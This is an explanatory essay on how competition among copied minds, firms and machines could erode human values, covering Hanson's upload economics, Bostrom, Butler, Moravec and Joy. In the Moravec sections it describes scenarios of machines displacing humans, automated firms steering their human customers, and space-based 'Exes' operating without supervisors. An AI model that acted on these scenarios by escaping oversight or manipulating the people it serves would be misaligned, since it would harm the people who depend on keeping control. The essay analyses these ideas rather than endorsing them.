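# Competition and the loss of human values: upload economies, "Meditations on Moloch" and other arguments made before 2019

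## What does it mean for competition to wear away values?

Value erosion is the gradual loss of things people care about because those who give them up outcompete those who keep them. People could lose anything from long lunches to consciousness. Before 2019, a few writers argued that competition among digital minds, firms or machines could cause this loss without anyone intending it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began in 1994 with a study of an economy run by copied human minds. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in 2004 whether evolution might keep producing cleverer and more complex beings while removing everything that makes their existence worth having. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a popular essay about the worry in 2014, called "Meditations on Moloch".

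The idea got the label "value erosion from competition" only in 2018, when Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, listed it as one of four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI. Dafoe described a situation in which each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting to the competition to gain more power and wealth. Both the steepness and the repetition matter, because a sacrifice that brings little advantage, or that comes up only once, leaves most of what people value in place.

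### Selection needs no villain

The underlying mechanism is selection, the process by which types that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up more of a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the conditions for it that the biologist Richard Lewontin and later authors put forward. These include that individuals differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some of the differences affect how many successors they leave. The conditions don't mention genes, and *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) observes that Darwin's logic seems to hold for any system of entities with these features. A firm that hands down its way of doing business can qualify, and so can a computer program. Experimenters have deliberately set up the conditions with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) and *Self-Replicating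 Language Models* (2026).

Nobody in such a population has to want the result. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect who regard many children as a blessing. Hutterite women had nine children on average, according to a 1953 study. A sect like that makes up a larger share of the population every generation, even if its members wish other families no harm.

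The spread of farming may be the largest example on record. Guive Assadi gives the following account in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, though he says it is only a plausible reading of the evidence. Farmers got more food per acre than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and therefore tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

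Competition can wear away values without anyone dying out, because people also change themselves to keep up, as the hunter-gatherers who took up farming did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this route from the other: competition can push conscientious actors to lower their own standards, and it can favour the least conscientious ones. Bostrom adds that foresight speeds up the change, since a group that expects to lose may drop the habits that put it at a disadvantage before any rival arrives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology only opens the door to a new way of living, and military and economic competition forces everyone through it.

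Value erosion could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. The problem would be which owners, with which wishes, still had any influence after a long time. This differs from misalignment, the more familiar worry about dangerous AI, in which a machine pursues a goal that its makers did not want.

### The arithmetic of reinvestment

A small advantage is enough to wear away values if it compounds. Suppose two lineages, the Savers and the Patrons, start equally rich. A lineage here is a line of people, firms or copied minds that hands down its habits along with its wealth. Either lineage can double its wealth each period by reinvesting everything. The Savers do this, but the Patrons spend a tenth of each period's gain on art, so their wealth grows by a factor of 1.9. After n periods the Patrons' share of the total is 1 / (1 + (2/1.9)ⁿ).

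| Periods | Savers' wealth (start = 1) | Patrons' wealth (start = 1) | Patrons' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 613 | 37% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 376,000 | 26% |
| 50 | 1,126 trillion | 87 trillion | 7% |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.6% |

The Patrons grow richer every period. After fifty periods they have 87 trillion times their original fortune, and in the next period alone they spend nearly nine trillion times that original fortune on art. But their share of all wealth has fallen from a half to a fourteenth.

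Changing the numbers affects how fast the Patrons' share shrinks more than whether it shrinks. If they spend 1% of their gains on art instead of 10%, they still hold 38% of all wealth after a hundred periods, but less than 1% after a thousand. Even if the Patrons start with 99% of all wealth, the Savers draw level in about ninety periods when the Patrons spend 10% of their gains on art. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model of competing types of AI, where control at the start can change how common each type is but not which type selection then favours.

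The assumption that art earns nothing back does matter. If painting kept the Patrons saner or won them customers, part of the tenth would count as investment and the gap would narrow. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects selection to remove "frills", meaning consumption that does not contribute in proportion to long-run productivity, but not everything pleasant. Some writers go further and argue that a patient agent could keep its values while giving up almost nothing.

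Hanson applies the same arithmetic to present-day finance. In his blog post *Dreamtime Finance*, he predicts that investment funds which reinvest most of their gains will eventually dominate prices, unless the world coordinates to block them. These funds follow something close to the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

### Extinction and the shrinking share

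Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of being can be outcompeted. In the usual biological sense, the losers' resources pass to the winners until the losers die out. In a milder sense, the losers survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth. The Patrons lose in this milder sense. In Bostrom's own argument, the losers are eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake.

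He considers even the milder fate a disaster because the fitness-maximisers consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use.

That reason depends on a premise the arithmetic doesn't include, which is that both groups are growing into the same finite stock of resources. Without it, the Savers take nothing from the Patrons. Bostrom thinks the premise would hold, because even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, and exponential growth soon overtakes that.

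Suppose that everything within reach has an owner after fifty periods. The Patrons permanently own a fourteenth of it, and the Savers, who have no interest in art, own the rest. If both lineages had been Patrons, they would have taken about three periods longer to reach the same total, because Patrons save less, but they would have owned all of it.

On this view the amount counts, and the share matters as a sign of how much has gone elsewhere. Bostrom accepts the consequence that non-eudaemonic agents who enlarged the total could be good for everyone else, even while reducing everyone else's fraction of it. He is less sure that the milder outcome is stable. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already own, but faster rivals would still reach unclaimed territory first, and he doubts that weaker agents could stop much stronger neighbours from seizing their property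 in the long run.

Hanson is much calmer about the same prospect. He writes that people who do not want to be copied in large numbers should get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". That is good news for people who care mainly about the comfort of their own descendants, but not for those who care how most of the universe ends up.

### What copying changes

How alarming this is depends on how long a period lasts. If a period is a human generation of 25 years, fifty periods take 1,250 years, and much else will happen first. Hanson makes this point about human evolution in general, arguing that the few centuries of rising wealth since industrialisation cover only about a dozen generations, and that the world now changes too fast for selection on human values to catch up.

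Digital minds would remove that protection. These writers mostly had uploads in mind. An upload is a working computer model of a particular human brain, made by scanning it. The technology is called whole brain emulation, and Hanson later shortened "emulation" to "em". In his 1994 account, engineers learn to model small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, then take a real brain apart, record the state of each unit and its connections, and run the whole as software. They don't need to understand how the brain thinks, which Hanson compares to moving a program to a new machine without understanding the program.

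Uploads can be copied almost instantly. A human couple can have about one child a year, as Bostrom points out, but a population of uploads might double in days or less. At one doubling a week, fifty periods take less than a year.

Uploads also need no childhood, because a copy of a trained lawyer is already trained when it is made. Gizmodo quotes Hanson's remark that humans "take decades to build" and need training one at a time.

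Inheritance also becomes exact. Human children often reject what their parents care about, which weakens any advantage that a set of values confers. A copy begins with all of the original's values, and its makers can check it against the original before they run it. But exact copying also slows selection, because perfect copies supply no new variation to select from. Bostrom answers that learning and enhancement would still produce new types, and that the original population would already include some people ready to copy themselves freely and give up leisure to get ahead.

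Little of this depends on scanning a brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists cheap duplication among the factors that could increase the number of digital minds, whatever their origin.

Fast copying also threatens average income. In a Malthusian condition, named after the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, population grows until average income falls to subsistence, the least that a person, or a copy running on rented hardware, needs to survive and keep working. Income per head rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom attributes the past two centuries of rising incomes to slow human reproduction and to people wanting fewer children than they could support. Uploads that copied themselves freely would have neither limit on their numbers. If their economy doubled every four weeks and their population doubled every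 week, average income would fall to an eighth of its level in four weeks. Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning about wages and loans.

In the table, the Patrons could afford their art because they were rich. At subsistence, a copy that spends a tenth of its income on art cannot pay for its hardware, so the Patrons would go extinct rather than just shrink as a share.

### One power or many

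All of this assumes that nobody can stop it. A multipolar scenario, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a future in which many agents compete and no single one is in control. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, notes that forecasting such a future requires knowing how the agents interact as well as what each one wants.

The opposite case is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this power must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that its followers enforce on one another. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were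 independent space colonies within reach.

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could hold off selection permanently. A single country that taxed its most competitive citizens to support its artists would lose ground to its neighbours, as the Patrons do to the Savers.

### The main texts, 1863 to 2016

- 1863: Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, *Mind Children*.
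- 1994: Hanson, *If Uploads Come First*.
- 1998: Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.
- 2004: Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution*, which had circulated in draft since May 2001.
- 2009: Hanson, "This Is the Dream Time".
- 2012: Kaj Sotala, *Technology will destroy human nature*.
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*.
- 2014: Alexander, "Meditations on Moloch".
- 2016: Hanson, *The Age of Em*, the subject of Alexander's *Book Review* that May.
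- 2016: Alexander, "Ascended Economy?"

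## When did writers begin to expect machines to outcompete people?

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler applied its ideas to machines. His letter, headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius", appeared in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler was a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, he got hold of Darwin's book soon after he reached the colony, and in 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue about it in the same paper.

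### Butler's argument, and how far he meant it

Butler begins by arguing that machines, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of his day, had developed far faster than animals or plants ever did. He treats them as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent. The watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. Some machines, like some animals, have small useless parts left over from an ancestor. Butler replaces natural selection with selection by people, who keep and improve the machines that serve them best. Because this process is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild, machines can advance without wanting anything.

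Butler argues that people are coming to serve the machines by feeding them, repairing them and building their offspring, and that every day more people spend their working lives this way. He expects people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thinks they will be fairly comfortable, because machines will need attendants and so will treat them well. But he notes that this protection would weaken if machines ever learned to reproduce without help.

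Samuel Butler ends "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. If readers object that this is impossible, he replies, they only prove that their servitude has begun. That doesn't follow, because people can depend on a thing without obeying it, as cities depend on wheat. But he was right that dependence can be irreversible. Early farmers could not return to hunting once there were too many of them for hunting to feed.

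In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler expanded the letter into three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". The people of Erewhon, a fictional country, were persuaded by a treatise making this argument and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The treatise adds a point missing from the letter, that anyone who fails to adopt better machines and scrap worse ones falls behind competitors who do, so people carry on the struggle for existence on the machines' behalf. This is an early form of the argument that competition forces everyone to adopt new technology.

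Butler, the first writer to predict that machines would supplant people, was at least half joking, and he made the prediction partly to show how plausible a bad analogy can sound. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought he was mocking Darwin, and Butler replied in the preface to the second edition that few things would be more distasteful to him. He hinted that he was aiming at a different book, one guilty of "the specious misuse of analogy". In a letter to Darwin, he said that he had first worked up the idea for fun and that the book he had in mind was Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*. He had also written a second newspaper article that treated machines as extra limbs that people add to their bodies, and he went on to develop that view in earnest.

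### Moravec's ladder of robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He meant this seriously and, unlike Butler, gave dates.

Moravec based the dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which he scaled up from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million tiny patches of the image, roughly ten times a second each. Moravec knew from building robot vision systems that each detection takes at least 100 computer instructions, so the retina's work is equivalent to about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain weighs about 75,000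 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 100 million MIPS. He then projected the historical growth of computing power forward to find when computers would reach that figure.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to pass through the stages of animal evolution. The table combines the dates he gave there for each stage with his two sets of computing estimates.

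| Generation | Animal equivalent | New ability | MIPS needed (1994) | MIPS needed (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2000–2010 | Reptile | Moving about and handling objects in ordinary places | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second, 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learning from reward and punishment | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Third, 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world | 1 million | 5 million |
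| Fourth, 2030–2040 | Human | Reasoning | 30 million | 100 million |

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) illustrates four generations of robots with the example of a robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. The owner of a first-generation robot has to move it or ask the manufacturer for new software. A second-generation robot gradually learns to use its other hand. A third-generation robot bangs its elbow many times in simulation, then cooks the real dinner correctly. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program that works on the simulator's tidy description of the world.

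Moravec had a record of missed dates by then. He told the journalist Charles Platt in 1995 that he had once expected machines to equal people by the mid-1980s, and that in 1978 he had added twenty years to that estimate (*Superhumanism*). In a note sent out with a 1992 essay, Moravec hoped for practical robots "that can at least clean" by the end of the decade. By his own count in 1999, only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and the smartest were barely a match for insects.

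His later forecasts were most accurate about hardware. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card for gamers that performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but the figure matches his estimate for the human brain, and the card came out well before 2040. In 1999 he also described a flat robot vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself, and shops now sell such machines.

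He expected that by 2010 a robot would be able to do almost any simple chore, but none could. When the company 1X opened orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned.

Moravec expected reasoning to be the last ability machines would acquire, but it came first. By 2026 AI systems without bodies outdid most professionals at mathematics and programming. They ran on neural networks, which Moravec had listed in 1991 among the well-publicised fads of the previous decade. Yet he had also explained why the order might be reversed. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it, so it should be easier to imitate. He put it last because he thought a reasoning program would need a robot's model of the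 world. Written text turned out to supply much of the knowledge that model would have provided. His forecast that robots will do every job better than people by about 2040 has yet to be tested.

### How people would lose the contest

Butler's machines rise because people find them useful, whereas Moravec describes machines and people bidding against each other for the same goods. He puts this most clearly in his book *Robot* (1999), in a passage that Bill Joy later made famous. When North and South America joined, Moravec writes, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems displaced almost all the southern marsupials. In a completely free market, superior robots would displace people in the same way. Robot firms would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and incidentally push the price of these things beyond human reach. People would be "squeezed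 out of existence" because they could not afford to live.

Suppose an acre of wheat brings its owner $300 a year in rent, and the same acre under solar panels could power robots whose work is worth $30,000. Robot firms bidding against one another would drive the rent towards $30,000, and anyone who still wanted to grow wheat there would have to charge many times more for it. People who live on wages would pay more for bread while robots did their jobs for less.

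But the owner of the acre becomes rich. The comparison with marsupials fails here, because marsupials did not own South America and could not charge the newcomers rent. Whether people starve in Moravec's market depends on what they own when wages collapse, and on whether anyone enforces their ownership afterwards. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) accepts that what people own matters, observing that employers can replace workers but that owners remain owners until they sell.

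### A pension from birth

Most people own too little to live on, and Moravec did not think a voting majority would put up with a small class of idle hereditary capitalists. He mentions a proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec himself preferred to expand social security. Governments would tax robot firms, pay out the money as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He compares the result to Kuwait and the other oil states, where foreign labour already does the work that robots would do, and to the life of hunter-gatherers in a good climate.

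In Moravec's proposal, robots would not vote, so people could keep writing the tax laws, and people could also write the robots' motives. He wanted to build all of corporate law into each automated firm to determine the firm's goals, along with clauses that would make law-abiding firms act together against any firm that broke the law. Antitrust rules would break up firms that grew too large. Some later writers dropped his assumption that human customers would still provide most of the firms' income.

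In the 1993 essay, Moravec calmly mentions two details that count against the scheme. He expects small self-governing tribes to set the taxes, and a tribe that taxes too heavily will lose its firms to one with lower taxes. Competition between tribes would therefore push down the pensions that are supposed to protect people from competition. He also expects firms to study their customers until they can steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers", but those customers are the voters who are supposed to be in charge. When Platt objected that the arrangement seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that drafting the laws for such firms would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

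Moravec did not expect the laws to hold everywhere. He thought high taxes on Earth would push firms to move their research into space. If a parent company then went bankrupt, its space division would carry on without customers, taxes or supervisors. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would also have to leave for space, giving up their pension, vote and right to live on Earth in exchange for a severance payment. Moravec called both the abandoned divisions and these people "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans.

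In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) argues that an entity among the Exes that falls behind its neighbours will probably become raw material for them. He expects the frontier to close before long, and success to depend more and more on making finer use of matter that someone already holds. Exes can redesign themselves on purpose, but they cannot foresee all the consequences, so "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

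Moravec thought decency would survive this competition. Each Ex would keep a rarely altered constitution of basic principles, and since Exes live indefinitely and remember billions of acquaintances, they would benefit from a reputation for honesty. This is a reasonable argument about how Exes would treat trading partners, but it gives them little reason to be decent to pensioners on Earth who have nothing to trade. He also expected the constitutions to evolve, with the more effective ones slowly spreading.

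### Why he called them children

Moravec was cheerful about the prospect, whereas Butler's letter had at least pretended to be appalled. Moravec's optimism came from his view of inheritance. He argued in 1991 that people pass on both their genes and a culture, which travels by example, speech, books and lately machines, and that the culture already contained much more information. Intelligent robots would allow that culture to continue without the genes. He called these machines "the children of our minds" because they would learn human skills and develop among human goals and values. Biological humans could stay on Earth in a kind of nature reserve, with industry in space paying for its upkeep.

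Moravec suggests that anyone who disliked being left behind could join the machines as an upload. He imagines a robot surgeon who copies a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, removing each layer once its copy proves accurate. The patient wakes in a new body, thinks ten thousand times faster, and soon turns down the capacity for boredom to work longer. Moravec responds "That's life" to friends' complaints that the patient has become more like a machine.

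The comparison with children is strongest when the machines are first made. Children who resemble their parents can have descendants who do not, and by Moravec's own account, selection would keep acting on the machines' constitutions for as long as they competed. If what matters is that human values continue, Moravec has explained how the machines would start with those values but has given only the argument from reputation for thinking they would keep them. Others, including Nick Land, have welcomed machine successors without asking that human values continue.

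Many readers recoiled from *Mind Children*. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called it as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a review essay.

### Bill Joy's alarm

The most widely read response was an essay for *Wired* by Joy (2000), a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made computers and software. *Why the future doesn't need us* describes how Joy came across *Robot* at about the same time as a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. This repeated Butler's point about dependence, and Joy was disturbed to find it persuasive.

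Joy concluded from *Robot* that "humans clearly face extinction". This is fair to Moravec's long-run view but gives little attention to his conditions. The passage about marsupials describes a completely free market, and Moravec then says that taxes could support people in style, perhaps for a long while. In his own preview of the book, he promises arrangements for a comfortable human life in an automated economy. Joy had quoted the lines about taxes, and called the whole scenario a textbook dystopia.

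His own main fear was that, because robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines could all copy themselves, one accident or one malicious group might do unlimited damage. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement by humanity not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally and that treaties against biological and chemical weapons had followed.

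Those precedents apply less well to Moravec's danger than to Joy's. The United States gave up biological weapons because it judged that they would make the country less secure. Robots that do useful work make their owners richer, so a country that renounced them would fall behind any country that kept them. The Erewhonians could safely smash their machines because they lived behind a mountain range with no rivals in reach. Joy himself saw part of the difficulty, noting that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, that commercial and military uses were hard to separate, and that a race, once begun, would be very hard to stop.

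## What did Robin Hanson expect if copied human minds came first?

In *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article that Moravec read in draft, Hanson asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy human minds before they learned to design them. Moravec expected engineers to write the programs that would make robots intelligent, but Hanson doubted that anyone would do this soon. Nine years of AI research had given him the impression that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt.

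An upload can do human work even if nobody understands how its brain works, and human work still pays well as long as no other machine can do it. An upload of a skilled worker would therefore earn a human income for the cost of running a computer. Hanson expected people to invest heavily in making uploads as soon as they realised this.

### How wages fall

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has already become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. That depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers the hardware plus whatever else the copy needs to make life worthwhile. If the wage is high enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its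 own brain and body and repay it from its earnings.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, and she stops making copies only when the wage reaches her minimum.

Suppose three equally able lawyers become uploads, and the hardware for each costs $2,000 a year. On top of that, the first demands $30,000 a year, the second $8,000 and the third $500. Suppose also that clients spend $100 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and that a million lawyers earn $100,000 each before the copying starts.

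| Wage | Lawyers that clients can pay for | Uploads still willing to add copies |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 million | All three |
| Just under $32,000 | 3.1 million | Second and third |
| Just under $10,000 | 10 million | Third only |
| $2,500 | 40 million | None |

The wage settles at $2,500 a year, and all forty million lawyers are copies of the third upload. The other two uploads refused to work for so little and have left the trade. The human lawyers have left too, because they can't live on that wage. Hanson accepts that most uploads might refuse, but argues that a few willing ones are enough to push wages down, because they can be copied.

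The third upload's copies get the jobs because she is the cheapest per contract. If the second could draft more than four times as many contracts a year, her copies would get them instead.

The example has a weak point, because the third upload's copies could act together to hold the wage just below $10,000 and still get all the work in the trade. In a footnote, Hanson assumes that there are enough uploads like her to make such a conspiracy fail. But elsewhere in the article he expects some families of copies to control prices by deciding centrally how many copies to make. Wages reach the floor only if several such families compete, or if the copies within a family undercut one another.

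Hanson expected investors to speed this up. He thought lenders would favor capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, as the most likely to repay. Lenders would also pay for copies to learn trades in which no upload had training, so the same few people would spread from law into other work. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

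Governments could forbid copying, but Hanson argued that without a world government some country would allow it. He also thought that delaying the first uploads would make the outcome less equal, because cheaper hardware would let them multiply faster and leave less room for latecomers.

### What copying rewards

Hanson expects selection to continue among the copies once copies of a few people fill the economy. He expects it to favour values that bring a lineage the highest long-term financial return, counting what it spends on new copies, skills and leisure. An upload who is reluctant to copy herself ends up with a smaller share of wealth and population. One who copies herself wildly because she likes the idea of having many copies becomes more numerous for a while, but then loses out too, because her copies earn less than they cost.

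For the same reason, Hanson does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. A copy too poor to work well would be a bad investment. Holidays would survive only if they improved the copies' work enough to cover their cost, not merely because they were pleasant.

Hanson also expects attitudes to death to change. A venture might give a copy a one-in-ten chance of earning fifty times what it costs, but otherwise leave the copy without money or hardware. A lineage that takes many such chances earns back five times its outlay. Someone who sees losing the hardware as death will turn the venture down, while someone who sees it as like forgetting a drunken party will accept, and her lineage will grow. Hanson thinks the wish for children would be the hardest value to change, but he expects selection to work against it too, because children cost far more than copied adults and rarely offer enough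 in return.

Hanson took part of this argument from economics. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, treated people's preferences as subject to selection, whereas economists usually take them as given. In their model, population size depends on how people choose to live. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that are biologically fittest given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People also follow the "golden rule" of saving, which Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains as the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations.

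Collins points out that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. Hanson could answer that selection has not caught up with modern life, as he says of Europe's low birth rates. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test on humans, because almost any behavior that doesn't fit the theory can be explained as a delay in selection.

Copying is also a form of asexual reproduction. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson cites work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual selection favours patient investors with accurate beliefs and a moderate dislike of risk. This dislike applies to risks to the lineage's whole fortune, so it is compatible with not minding the loss of one copy.

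### Growth when factories can make workers

Hanson put the economics into equations in 1998 and developed them into a paper by 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard model of growth and changes what counts as labour:

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ, where L = H + U

Y is the economy's output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. For example, if α is 0.25, 10% more labour gives about 2.4% more output. Labour now includes both people, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U.

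At first these machines cost too much, so U is zero and the labour force grows only as fast as the human population. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers until these workers bring the same return as ordinary computers. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. The lawyers' wage would behave similarly, falling from $2,500 to $1,500 if their hardware fell to $1,000 a year.

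The growth rate of output is

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets a at 1% a year, h at 1.5%, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He has computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7%. When machines take over human work, labour's exponent moves from the human term to the computer term, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27.

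- Before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year
- After: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23 = 45% a year

In Hanson's scenario, copied minds cut the time the economy takes to double from 16 years to 18 months. Growth speeds up because labour gets cheaper as quickly as computers do, and because the economy can reinvest its output in workers as well as equipment.

The labour force doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so output per worker halves every two years. But people could still grow rich if they kept a constant fraction of all capital, because their income per head would then rise almost as fast as the economy.

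In a second version of the model, machines first take the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage. Doing these jobs more cheaply makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they collapse. The fact that machines have raised wages for two centuries is therefore poor evidence that they always will. In the model, human wages can also keep rising with the economy if customers insist on human waiters or nurses, so that human labour still provides a twentieth of the combined contribution of labour and capital to output. The economy then doubles every 27 months.

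Hanson called his estimates conservative because he assumed diminishing returns and steady technological progress. Other assumptions favour fast growth, such as that new machines appear instantly and never wear out. The equation also has no term for shortages of land or raw materials. To show that such growth was not absurd, Hanson cited his own projection from economic history, which gave a median date of about 2025 for the economy to start doubling every year or two. In 2025 the world economy was still growing by a few per cent a year.

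### The Age of Em

Hanson's earlier *If Uploads Come First* describes how an upload economy would begin, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes life in one, including details such as its cooling pipes and swear words. He assumes that ems are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard results from economics and other fields.

Ems can run at different speeds, and the hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed. A day of an em's life therefore costs about the same whether it takes a day or a minute and a half. The typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, so it lives almost three years in one calendar day. Ems at that speed must be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay, which is one reason Hanson expects them to crowd into a few dense cities.

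Speed would also change how firms work. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) suggested replacing the top 21 managers of a large firm with one manager running 21 times faster, who would have much less need for meetings.

All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and he compares their members to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The copies might work twelve hours of each subjective day.

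Short-lived copies that Hanson calls "spurs" do most of the work. In the 2012 talk he describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off, so he remembers a life of two-hour working days. But if he is awake for sixteen hours a day, he and his copies work 2,000 hours for every 14 hours of leisure.

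In Hanson's scenario, the em economy doubles every month, much faster than in his 2001 paper. He gives two reasons. First, factories today need about one to three months to make as much machinery as they contain, and an economy that could also make its workers might copy itself about as fast. Second, farming and then industry each raised the growth rate by a large factor, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. The second reason extrapolates from two earlier jumps, and Hanson admits that it is a weak clue.

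In Hanson's scenario, ems (copied human minds) do every job more cheaply than people, so people have to retire. They start out owning everything the em economy grows from, including land, shares and patents. If $10,000 in an investment fund grew in step with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $41 million after a year. Anyone who relied on wages and owned nothing would get none of this, so Hanson advises people to acquire other assets or insurance beforehand. The human share of all wealth would still fall, though the total would rise quickly.

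Hanson thinks that ems might lose much of the human inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but that the brain is too complex for them to lose any major human capacity completely. He also expects poverty to push them back towards the values of farming societies, with more respect for work, religion and hierarchy and less interest in leisure and variety. He sees the present as an exception, a "dream time" in which people are rich enough to live by values that do not help them compete.

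The era might last only a year or two, though the typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years. Hanson does not try to predict what would follow.

### How sure he is, and why he does not mind

In a passage Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, Hanson says that if his key assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the situations that might follow. Without that condition, he expects it to be useful in at least 10%. These percentages measure how often the book would help, so many of its details could be wrong even if the estimates are right.

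In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said he was describing this world, not advocating it. But in the 1994 article he recommended speeding up the development of uploads, and in the book he recommended faster work on modelling brain cells, so he at least prefers an early em era to a late one.

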